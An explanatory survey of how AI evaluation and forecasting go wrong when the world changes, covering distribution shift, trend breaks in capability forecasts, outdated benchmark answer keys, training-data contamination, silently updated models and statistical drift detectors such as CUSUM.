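# Evaluating and forecasting AI when the world does not stay fixed

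## What it means to assume that the world stays fixed

AI evaluation measures what artificial intelligence systems can do and how they behave. AI forecasting uses those measurements, along with data on spending, computing power and research effort, to estimate what later systems will do. Evaluators mostly use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. They give the same benchmark to one model after another, and the best result any model has achieved by a given date is called the frontier. Companies, regulators and buyers then use the results to make decisions that take effect months or years later. Anyone who uses an old measurement for a new decision assumes that something has stayed the same since the measurement.

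Evaluators seldom state the assumption that the world stays fixed. They may be assuming that the test questions, the people the system is compared with, the speed of progress, or the setting where the system is used will not change. The assumption can be harmless for one of these and badly wrong for another.

### Stationarity and distribution shift

Statisticians call a process stationary if it keeps the same probabilities over time. Take an email filter. Each input $x$ is a message, and each message has a correct answer $y$, "spam" or "not spam". Let $P_t(x, y)$ be the joint distribution at time $t$: the probability that a message arriving at time $t$ is $x$ and has $y$ as its correct answer. Stationarity then means

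$$P_t(x, y) = P_s(x, y) \quad \text{for all times } t \text{ and } s.$$

When each observation depends on earlier ones, as with prices or temperatures, the full definition of stationarity covers whole sequences of observations. In a stationary world, new messages still arrive every minute, but the proportions of different kinds of message stay the same, so the filter's error rate last year is a fair estimate of its error rate next year. Data without this property is non-stationary. A distribution shift is a difference between the data that analysts built a model on and the data they now apply it to.

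The joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x \mid y),$$

where $P_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer $y$ given the input $x$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, uses this split to separate three kinds of shift by what moves and what stays.

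In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) describes a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic data. Over the years, the business may get more customers who are thirty-year-old tenants, while a customer of that kind remains as likely to buy as before.

In label shift, some answers become more or less common, while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. People with flu have the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more people have flu in January. Suppose a test detects 90% of infected people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If one person in ten is infected, half of the positive results are right. If one in a hundred is infected, only one positive result in twelve is right, even though the test's error rates are the same.

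Concept drift occurs when the right answer for a given input changes while the inputs stay the same. People ask "Who is the prime minister?" in the same words and as often as before, but the answer is different after an election. Benchmark answer keys go out of date in the same way.

Real data rarely shift in only one way. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors, taken between 1905 and 2013, to test whether a model can identify the sitter's sex. Hairstyles and clothing changed over the century, and the same haircut might not indicate the same sex in 1925 and in 1975, so the inputs and the correct answers for a given input plausibly shifted together.

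Terminology varies too. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. The narrower sense, in which the correct answers change, is worth keeping because it calls for a different remedy from covariate shift. After covariate shift, the evaluator needs a new mix of questions but can keep the old answers, whereas concept drift requires replacing the answers.

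### Trends, jumps and breaks

Someone who extends a rising line through past AI results expects change but treats the pattern of change as fixed. The statistician Rob Hyndman makes the general point in R-bloggers' *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* that forecasters rarely assume an unchanging environment, but normally assume that the way it changes will continue.

The best-known trend line in AI forecasting comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, at which its statistical model predicts that the agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. Call the frontier value $H_t$. A steady exponential trend is

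$$\log H_t = a + b\,t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The level $H_t$ keeps rising, but the process that generates it stays constant. The intercept $a$, the slope $b$ and the distribution of the errors $\varepsilon_t$ do not depend on the date, so the doubling time, $\log 2 / b$, is the same every year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used such a line in January 2026 to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year, and revisited the forecast a month later in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The longest horizon measured by January was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra guessed 24 hours, to allow for a possible recent acceleration. In February METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and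 Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100.

The old trend may still have held, because the measurement's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Such an interval is computed from a sample, using a method that would give a range containing the true value for 95% of samples drawn from the same process. The old trend, carried forward to February, gives between six and seven hours, which lies inside the interval, so the measurement was compatible with both that trend and a much faster one. Cotra's revision also relied on other evidence. For example, the model succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours.

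A trend can stop holding in several ways. A structural break is a point in time at which the trend's level or slope changes. A one-off jump is a break in level alone, where the line moves up on one date and then climbs as fast as before. After a break in slope, the line climbs faster or slower from that date onward. In a gradual change of slope, the speed shifts a little all the time, so there is no single break date. The table shows an invented case of each kind for a quantity that had been doubling every six months, with its value given as a multiple of what the old line would predict.

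| What happens today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump: the level doubles once, slope unchanged | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Break in slope: doubling time falls to four months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gradual change: one more doubling per year is added to the pace, spread evenly over each year | 1.4 | 4 | 23 |

After one year, the level alone does not distinguish the jump from the break in slope, and after two years the break in slope and the gradual change coincide. This is one reason it is hard to settle the argument over whether AI progress sped up in 2024.

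The usefulness of old data also depends on the kind of change. After a structural change, a forecaster may choose to keep only the most recent data, whereas a good statistical model can handle gradual change without discarding older data, according to *The basic steps in a forecasting task*, from an OTexts forecasting textbook. In a stationary task, a longer record usually provides more evidence, according to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of AI agents that learn from trial and error. The survey adds that when conditions change, an old record can be obsolete or misleading, but it can become useful again if the earlier conditions return.

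### Four things that can move

Suppose a company tests an AI coding assistant in March, finds that it beats the company's own programmers, and gives it work in November because of that result. By then, the assistant, the test, the programmers or the surrounding world may have changed.

Providers do change systems without changing the product's name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier work that compared the March and June 2023 releases of ChatGPT's underlying model and found that they behaved differently on several tasks. Evaluators can guard against this by testing a dated version that the provider promises not to alter.

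When people grade a test, it can change without anyone editing it, because their standards can change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. Its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed, though individual scores were unsteady. Between rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings. Its apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's score. Because that correction is so uncertain, it is safer to conclude that the study could not establish an improvement than that there was none.

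The comparison group's performance changes as the people in it learn. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters working without AI help reached 75.1% accuracy in an early wave of the experiment and 82.7% in a later one. In the later wave, the form of AI assistance that had worked best earlier no longer gave a statistically significant benefit, and one form that showed the AI's judgments and confidence now made the raters less accurate. A statement such as "AI help improves human accuracy" was therefore true of those raters at their earlier level of experience.

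The world around an AI system can change after an evaluation. *From More to Better* (2026) describes a two-week experiment on a coding agent that covers routine debugging, after which users start using the agent for code migrations, the work of moving software from one platform or language to another. More data from the same two weeks would not show how well the agent handles migrations. If it solves 80% of 1,000 debugging tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 tasks it shrinks to about 0.8, but both intervals apply only to debugging. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that a statistical result concerns the declared distribution and does not automatically transfer to shifted tasks. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that statistical significance on the day a medical AI is deployed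 does not guarantee reliability afterwards, because patient populations, disease prevalence and clinical practice all change.

### Change from outside and self-caused change

Some changes, such as a flu season or a recession, would happen whether or not anyone had built the AI system under study. Other changes happen because someone released the system or published an analysis of it. When employers start to screen applicants by algorithm, applicants rewrite their CVs, and the algorithm then has to screen CVs unlike the ones its designers tested it on.

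*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. In the usual mathematical model of an agent, the environment goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, whatever policy $\pi$ (rule for choosing actions) the agent follows. After release, people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to the policy, so the probability becomes $P_\pi(s' \mid s, a)$, which the paper calls endogenous non-stationarity. The paper accordingly calls an evaluation static if its distribution of test cases does not depend on $\pi$, and dynamic if the cases include other parties who adapt to what the system does. An ordinary benchmark is static, however many tasks it includes.

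An evaluator can detect outside change by measuring again, and past data may include similar changes, such as earlier recessions and flu seasons. But people cannot react to a new system before they encounter it, so earlier data cannot contain their reactions. Forecasts can also change what they predict, as when a published election forecast alters turnout. Researchers call this performative prediction.

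Trivedi and colleagues do not settle how much any of this matters in a given case. Theirs is a position paper, and it opens with an invented example in which rival booking agents leave fully booked restaurants empty. They also accept that reactions to weak systems may be small and that fixed-world methods should keep working in narrow domains.

### Wrong numbers and missing questions

Assuming that the world stays fixed can lead to a wrong measurement. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and can vote that both are bad. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 such comparisons between models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% of votes in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. An analyst who assumed that voters' standards had stayed the same would wrongly conclude that these unchanged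 models had become much worse.

A voter rejects both answers if the better one falls short of a threshold, $\max(q_a, q_b) < r$, where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the perceived qualities and $r$ is the threshold. A rise in $r$ therefore produces the same votes as a fall in quality. Harder prompts could also lead to more rejections, but the increase remained after controlling for prompts and appeared within the same voters over time. Across the whole site, including new models, assuming that the world stays fixed misleads in the opposite direction. The share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, which looks like stagnation, although an average model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month. Judgments of which model in a pair was better were stable in 2024, with no trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes.

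The other harm is that the model can't answer questions about changes it has no variable for. The trend line for time horizons depends only on the date, so it can't show what happens if companies slow their purchases of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth rate of the time horizon as proportional to the growth rate of computing power for research and development, so halving one halves the other. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth from about 2028, moves the forecast for a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

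Those four years depend on what the new model itself holds fixed. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the proportionality seen up to 2025 will persist. Their check on this uses only two families of models, and they do not consider it decisive. They also assume that computing power, rather than research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Although the model can be used to study a slowdown, this second assumption excludes by construction a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research without extra hardware.

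This second harm is harder to notice, because later measurements eventually contradict a wrong forecast, but nothing signals that a variable is missing. Data collection can have the same gap. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that important questions may become impossible to answer after deployment if developers do not design their measurements with evaluation in mind.

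Every analysis holds something fixed, and often works because of it, so analysts need not try to let everything vary. Chen and colleagues could detect the change in voters' standards only because the AI models stayed the same, and Zhang and colleagues needed their unchanged idea for the same purpose. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, lists several habitual assumptions of this sort, including that the future will resemble an average over present behaviour and that one can study a system apart from its surroundings. The post allows that someone could defend any of these assumptions, but warns against never considering them.

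An analyst therefore has to decide which things to hold fixed and for how long. The answer differs greatly between systems. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests that approval of a stable classifier in a stationary environment might remain valid for years, while an AI agent in a shifting market might need recertification within weeks. The paper gives these periods as rough orders of magnitude, without supporting data.

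## Benchmarks whose answers and conditions go out of date

A benchmark can go out of date even if nobody edits it. The answer key of SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023, still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a mark. The websites and software that some tasks depend on also change, and test questions end up in the text that developers train models on. The company behind a model can also update or withdraw it, so researchers may be unable to repeat last year's test on the same model.

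### Outdated answer keys

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured the problem of outdated answers in five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025 they looked up the current answers, starting with Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia had no answer, a program split the question into smaller ones, searched the web up to 15 times and wrote an answer from the results. Jiang and colleagues then put the questions to eight language models released in 2023 and 2024.

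Each question $i$ now has three answers: $y_i$ in the benchmark's key, $y_i^*$ from the search, and $\hat{y}_i$ from the model. Let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Over $n$ time-sensitive questions, the three metrics are

$$\text{Dataset Drift Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

$$\text{Evaluation Misleading Rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

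$$\text{Temporal Alignment Gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\right)$$

The Dataset Drift Score is the share of answers in the benchmark's answer key that are out of date. The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of questions on which a model is marked wrong for giving the current answer. The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy against current facts minus its accuracy against the key, so a positive gap means that the key understates the model's accuracy.

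Take ten invented time-sensitive questions with a key from 2022, and suppose that three of the answers have changed since. The Dataset Drift Score is 30%. Two models take the test:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the seven unchanged questions | 6 | 7 |
| Gives the 2022 answer to the three changed questions | 3 | 1 |
| Gives the current answer to the three changed questions | 0 | 2 |
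| **Score according to the key** | **9** | **8** |
| **Answers that are right today** | **6** | **9** |
| Evaluation Misleading Rate | 0% | 20% |
| Temporal Alignment Gap | −30 points | +10 points |

The newer model knows more and scores lower.

In the real benchmarks, the reported Dataset Drift Scores ranged from 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions. The last column below is each score multiplied by the share of that benchmark's questions that are time-sensitive.

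| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive | Outdated, of time-sensitive | Outdated, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

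Outdated reference answers lower a total score only modestly. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini lost marks for giving current answers to 23% of the time-sensitive questions, which lowered its total score by about 4.5 points. A difference of that size could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

The study's highest and lowest drift scores, 64% for BoolQ and 24% for Natural Questions, are inconsistent with its other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer, as found by search, to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where the key had a different answer. The model, key and search therefore agreed on 60.7%, so at most 39% of the key can be out of date. On Natural Questions, the model's answer matched only the search on 24.1% of the questions and only the key on another 11.0%. The key and search differ in both cases, so at least 35% of the key must be out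 of date. A language model judged which answers matched, but human checkers found it 97% accurate, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Both published scores equal, to two decimal places, the share of current answers that a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave on the same benchmark, which looks like a copying error. "About a third" is probably a safer summary of how much is out of date than the published range.

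The retrieved answers also contain errors, which can make a correct answer key look outdated. Annotators checked 105 of the answers and judged about 90% accurate. The search program's instructions allowed it to use information that was not the most recent, which hides some real changes. The eight models were also small. Seven had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's budget model. Larger models probably know more current answers and so lose more marks when the key is outdated, but Jiang and colleagues did not test any.

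BoolQ also pairs each question with a passage. When GPT-4o-mini was given the passages, its Temporal Alignment Gap fell from +4 points to −15. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to outdated text misleading the model. But a model taking a reading test should follow the passage, so an old BoolQ answer is wrong only when the benchmark is used to measure knowledge.

### Websites and software that change

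Tests of web agents, AI systems that operate a browser, go out of date faster because their tasks depend on websites that can change. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, a benchmark from 2023. In 47% of them, the task no longer worked or the recorded steps that count as correct were outdated.

Evaluators repair such tests, but each team does it differently. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence WebVoyager* that more than 75 of them contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. One team had moved the dates forward by eight months, and *Back to Basics* (2026) moved them forward by three years. An agent may have to click through a calendar month by month, so a more distant date can make the task harder. Teams also drop different tasks.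 *Back to Basics* kept 536 of the 643, and *RMSWeb* (2026) kept 588. Two papers that report WebVoyager scores may therefore have run different tests.

Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark and tested OpenAI's Operator agent on the new version. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, while OpenAI had reported 87% on the original. The original's ageing accounts for an unknown part of that gap, because the new version also drops easy questions and fails an agent that leaves the named website.

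Even a careful evaluation on live sites can include failures that the agent did not cause. In *WebFovea* (2026), 13 of 100 public tasks had reference answers that were outdated or used a different definition from the site's, and 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network.

Software changes as well. *Still Fresh?* (2026) tracks a test of whether systems can find the right passages in the documentation of LangChain, a programming toolkit. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the toolkit's main repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628. The evaluator's own tools can also change. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the software through which a model reads and edits the code. A jump in Epoch AI's scores at that date may come from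 the scaffold rather than the models.

### Questions that leak into training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which can include benchmark questions and their solutions. A model trained on them can answer from memory, which researchers call contamination.

SWE-bench Verified is the most prominent example of a benchmark going out of date. OpenAI released it in 2024 and gave two reasons for abandoning it, contamination and faulty grading, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that the tests in at least 59.4% of those rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a model could hardly score much above 84% without having seen the answers. The best score had already reached 80.9%.

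The usual way to look for contamination is to compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Several recent comparisons found a drop:

- *MathArena* (2025) compared the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Many models did better on the older one than their 2025 results would suggest, often by 10% to 20%.
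- In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems from before its cutoff. Only 29 problems were recent enough to be clean for all three models tested.
- In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoff than on the full set. The largest drop was 3.99%.

A drop could instead occur because the later questions are harder. In medicine, a model may also fail on new cases because its knowledge is out of date. *LiveMedBench* attributes the drop to both outdated knowledge and leakage, without separating their effects.

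Other comparisons found no drop. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed bugs from early 2024 and early 2025 at similar rates. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents try to rediscover published scientific findings. Among tasks of equal difficulty, they did not consistently do better on older findings, but the test has only 40 tasks and wide margins of error.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Test of Time* that the disagreement comes from how evaluators write the questions. They had a language model turn mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs, and on average scored 2.2 points higher. But when the researchers blanked out words in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in, scores were lower for papers from after the cutoffs. On one set of abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet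 fell from 45.1% to 41.5%, although on another set the drops were only 0.7 to 2.3 points. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is known for showing a similar drop, which disappeared when the problems were reworded.

Remembering a paper's exact wording helps a model fill in a blank but not solve a reworded problem. But rewording can also conceal leakage. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in questions and 17.5% of the generated problems. So a benchmark may still have leaked into the training data even if scores do not drop.

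It is also unclear whether contamination is becoming more or less of a problem. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) finds more contamination in newer frontier models than in earlier ones on a test of tax law. But in *BenchChecker* (2026), removing contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified lowered the success rate of 2023 models by 42.5% and that of 2025 models by only 5.2%. Both results can be true if newer models have seen more of the questions but depend less on having seen them.

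Leakage does the most harm when it affects some models more than others. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 forecasting questions, some of which were about events that happened before the models' cutoffs. The ranking on the 94 questions without leakage correlated at only 0.53 with the ranking on all 208. Part of that disagreement is due to chance, since 94 questions give a less precise ranking than 208.

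### Models that change behind the same name

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked whether dated versions of models stay the same. For more than four months they monitored 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to possible first words or word pieces of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed, because each request shares hardware with other requests. The researchers therefore compared the averages of adjacent 24-hour periods, and reported a change only if the difference was far outside the endpoint's normal range.

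The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, or show whether the answers got better or worse. Of the four companies the researchers asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. Anyone can download these, so an evaluator who needs a fixed version can run a private copy.

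Monitoring an endpoint this way would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only the model's text, comparing statistics such as word counts between two dates.

Critics of the 2023 study of ChatGPT's March and June versions said it mistook a change in behaviour for a change in capability. For example, if a model starts to wrap its code in extra formatting, an automatic check may reject the code even though it is as good as before. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared two openly different versions, so it did not show a silent update.

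Companies also withdraw models. When Zhang and colleagues reran LiveCodeBench with reworded problems, they could use only two of the four models they wanted, because the developers had retired the others.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest way to keep an answer key from going out of date is to put a date in the question. "Who was prime minister on 1 March 2022?" will always have the same answer. But a dated question tests knowledge of the past, so testing whether a model is up to date requires the question without the date. For web tasks, Akkil and colleagues use relative dates. Their hotel search always begins 20 days after the day of the test, which also keeps the calendar equally hard to use whenever the test is run. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) avoids tying tasks to particular sites and grades only the information the agent brings back.

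Regularly replacing the questions deals with both outdated answers and leaks, and it has become cheap. *YourBench* (2025) describes a program that writes questions from any set of documents. It recreated seven parts of MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, for under $15, and the models ranked in the same order as on the original. However, their scores were lower, and human checkers judged only about 85% of the program's questions valid.

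Those lower scores show the main drawback of replacing a benchmark, which is that old and new results are hard to compare. If a model gets 70% on last year's questions and another gets 65% on this year's, the second model may be worse or the new questions may be harder. The scores alone can't show which, unless the two tests share some questions or some models took both. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises to archive every old version of its web benchmark so that earlier results remain interpretable. Archiving is not enough when a benchmark uses a live website, because the site changes, so *RMSWeb* runs all its models within the same period. A replacement may not last long either. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, and later reported that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

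Frozen copies of websites make runs repeatable but less realistic. They usually cover few sites and leave out much of what makes the real web difficult, such as pop-ups and elaborate date pickers. They can also reward an agent for learning one design. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses three websites in six versions each, imitating different eras of web design, and gives agents the same 231 goals on every version. Agents that work from screenshots were vulnerable to design changes, and agents that work from text became brittle after training on a single version. This method varies the websites while keeping the experiment controlled, but it tests only the changes that the benchmark's designers thought of.

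A private test set protects against leaks only while its questions stay private, and an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. Outsiders also cannot check a private test for mistakes, and OpenAI's audit found many in a popular benchmark. The answers in a private test can still go out of date.

A more ambitious way to refresh a benchmark is to make it part of training. Annotators look for cases that the current model gets wrong, developers train the next model on data that include those cases, and the cycle repeats. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that this process can stop improving models after three rounds. Their result does not apply to a benchmark that only replaces old test questions with new ones.

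Suppose a perfect model exists, the initial data are representative, and developers can always get the error rate down to $\varepsilon$ on whatever data they have. The first model is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, and those failures make up half of the next round's data. The second model's error on that mixture is also at most $\varepsilon$, so it fails on at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of the first model's failures. Both models are therefore wrong together on at most $2\varepsilon^2$ of all cases. Adding a third model and taking a majority vote gives an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the vote's error is at most 0.11% by the same reasoning.

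Further rounds may not reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues showed that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which the vote's error never falls below $\varepsilon^2/8$, because a later model can meet its target on the growing mixture while failing on cases that earlier models got right. This is a worst case, but the error also levelled off above zero in their simulations with one image dataset and one language dataset. Mislabelled cases add to the problem because no model can learn a random label. Annotators keep finding these cases as failures, so they come to fill a large part of the benchmark. Shirali and colleagues also analysed a layered design that runs three of these three-round cycles in sequence and combines the resulting models. It reduces the error to order $\varepsilon^3$ but takes nine rounds of data collection.

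## Detecting that incoming data have changed

Jiang and colleagues found outdated benchmark answers by looking up each one again. Nobody can do that for every request that reaches a deployed AI system, so engineers use statistical monitors. A monitor compares incoming data with older data and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. A good monitor raises few false alarms and has a short detection delay, which is the number of observations between a change and the alarm it triggers. An engineer can usually shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms.

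### Comparing an old batch with a new one

The simplest monitors wait for a batch of new data and compare it with a batch of old data.

| Method | Input | Output | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Old and new items, without correct answers | A p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed | The items in each batch are independent |
| Classifier test | The same | A p-value, and a list of the new items that look least like old ones | The same, with enough data to train a classifier |
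| Label-shift estimation | A working classifier, old items with correct answers, new items without them | The new share of each answer | Only the shares of the answers have changed, and the old data include every answer |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a classic two-sample test for data with one number per item, such as the length of a message. For every value $z$, the analyst works out the share of old items and the share of new items at or below $z$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

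$$Z = \sup_z \left|F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|.$$

Kernel tests can compare batches in which each item is described by many numbers. They use a measure of similarity to check whether items resemble others in their own batch more than they resemble items in the other batch.

An image has thousands of pixels, so analysts usually compress it before testing whether the data have changed. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to do this on two collections of small images, which they altered in ways including noise, rotations and changes in the mix of classes. The best summary overall was the set of probabilities that an ordinary image classifier gave to each of ten classes. They ran one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class and, because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, made the p-value threshold ten times smaller. This procedure detected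 47% of the shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. It detected 54% of large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small shifts.

For a classifier test, the analyst labels each item "old" or "new", trains a classifier on half of the data to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. Suppose the second half has 100 old and 100 new items and the classifier gets 120 of the 200 right. Guessing would get at least 120 right only about 0.3% of the time, so the data have probably changed. Training uses up data, and in experiments by Rabanser and colleagues this test detected only 21% of shifts when given 100 images. An advantage of the test is that the analyst can look at the items the classifier most confidently labeled new.

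Label-shift estimation goes further and measures the change. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier whose developers trained it when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly gives a positive result for 5% of patients, and the hospital wants to know the true rate. Under label shift, patients with pneumonia look the same on an X-ray as they did before, and so do patients without it. The classifier therefore makes each kind of mistake as often as it used to. If $\hat{y}$ is its output and $q$ stands for probabilities in the new data, then

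$$q(\hat{y} = i) = \sum_j C_{ij}\, q(y = j), \qquad C_{ij} = P_{\text{old}}(\hat{y} = i \mid y = j).$$

The analyst measures the confusion matrix $C$ on old data with known answers, finds the share of new data that the classifier assigns to each class, and uses both to solve for the true class shares there, $q(y = j)$.

The flu test described earlier, for example, detects 90% of infected people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If it flags 18% of the people tested this week, the infected share $\pi$ satisfies $0.18 = 0.9\pi + 0.1(1 - \pi)$, so $\pi$ is 10%. If it flags 26%, $\pi$ is 20%.

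The solution divides by the difference between the two rates, here 0.8. With a poor test that flags 55% of infected and 45% of healthy people, the difference is 0.1, and a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. If the two rates are equal, the matrix has no inverse and the method fails. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with a maximum-likelihood alternative that uses the classifier's probabilities.

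The estimate is also wrong if the label-shift assumption is false. Suppose a new strain of flu appears and the test detects only 60% of cases. If 20% of people are infected, the test flags 20% of everyone, and the formula gives an infected share of 12.5%, with no sign in the calculation that this is wrong.

All three methods suit a single comparison. Someone who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, warn that correcting for this with a stricter threshold for each test makes the monitor too conservative.

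### CUSUM

Sequential methods allow a check after every item. The best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It requires two distributions, $f_0$ for observations before the change and $f_1$ for observations after it. The evidence from observation $x_t$ is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}.$$

The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the average of $\ell_t$ is negative before the change and positive afterwards. The positive average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

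Someone who suspected a change at item $k$ would add up the evidence from $k$ onwards. Since nobody knows $k$, CUSUM uses whichever $k$ gives the largest sum, and zero if every sum is negative:

$$S_t = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{k \le t} \sum_{i=k}^{t} \ell_i\Big).$$

Every one of these sums contains $\ell_t$. Without it, they are the sums for item $t-1$, together with an empty sum for a change at $t$ itself, and the largest of those is $S_{t-1}$. So the monitor only has to store one number:

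$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ell_t).$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

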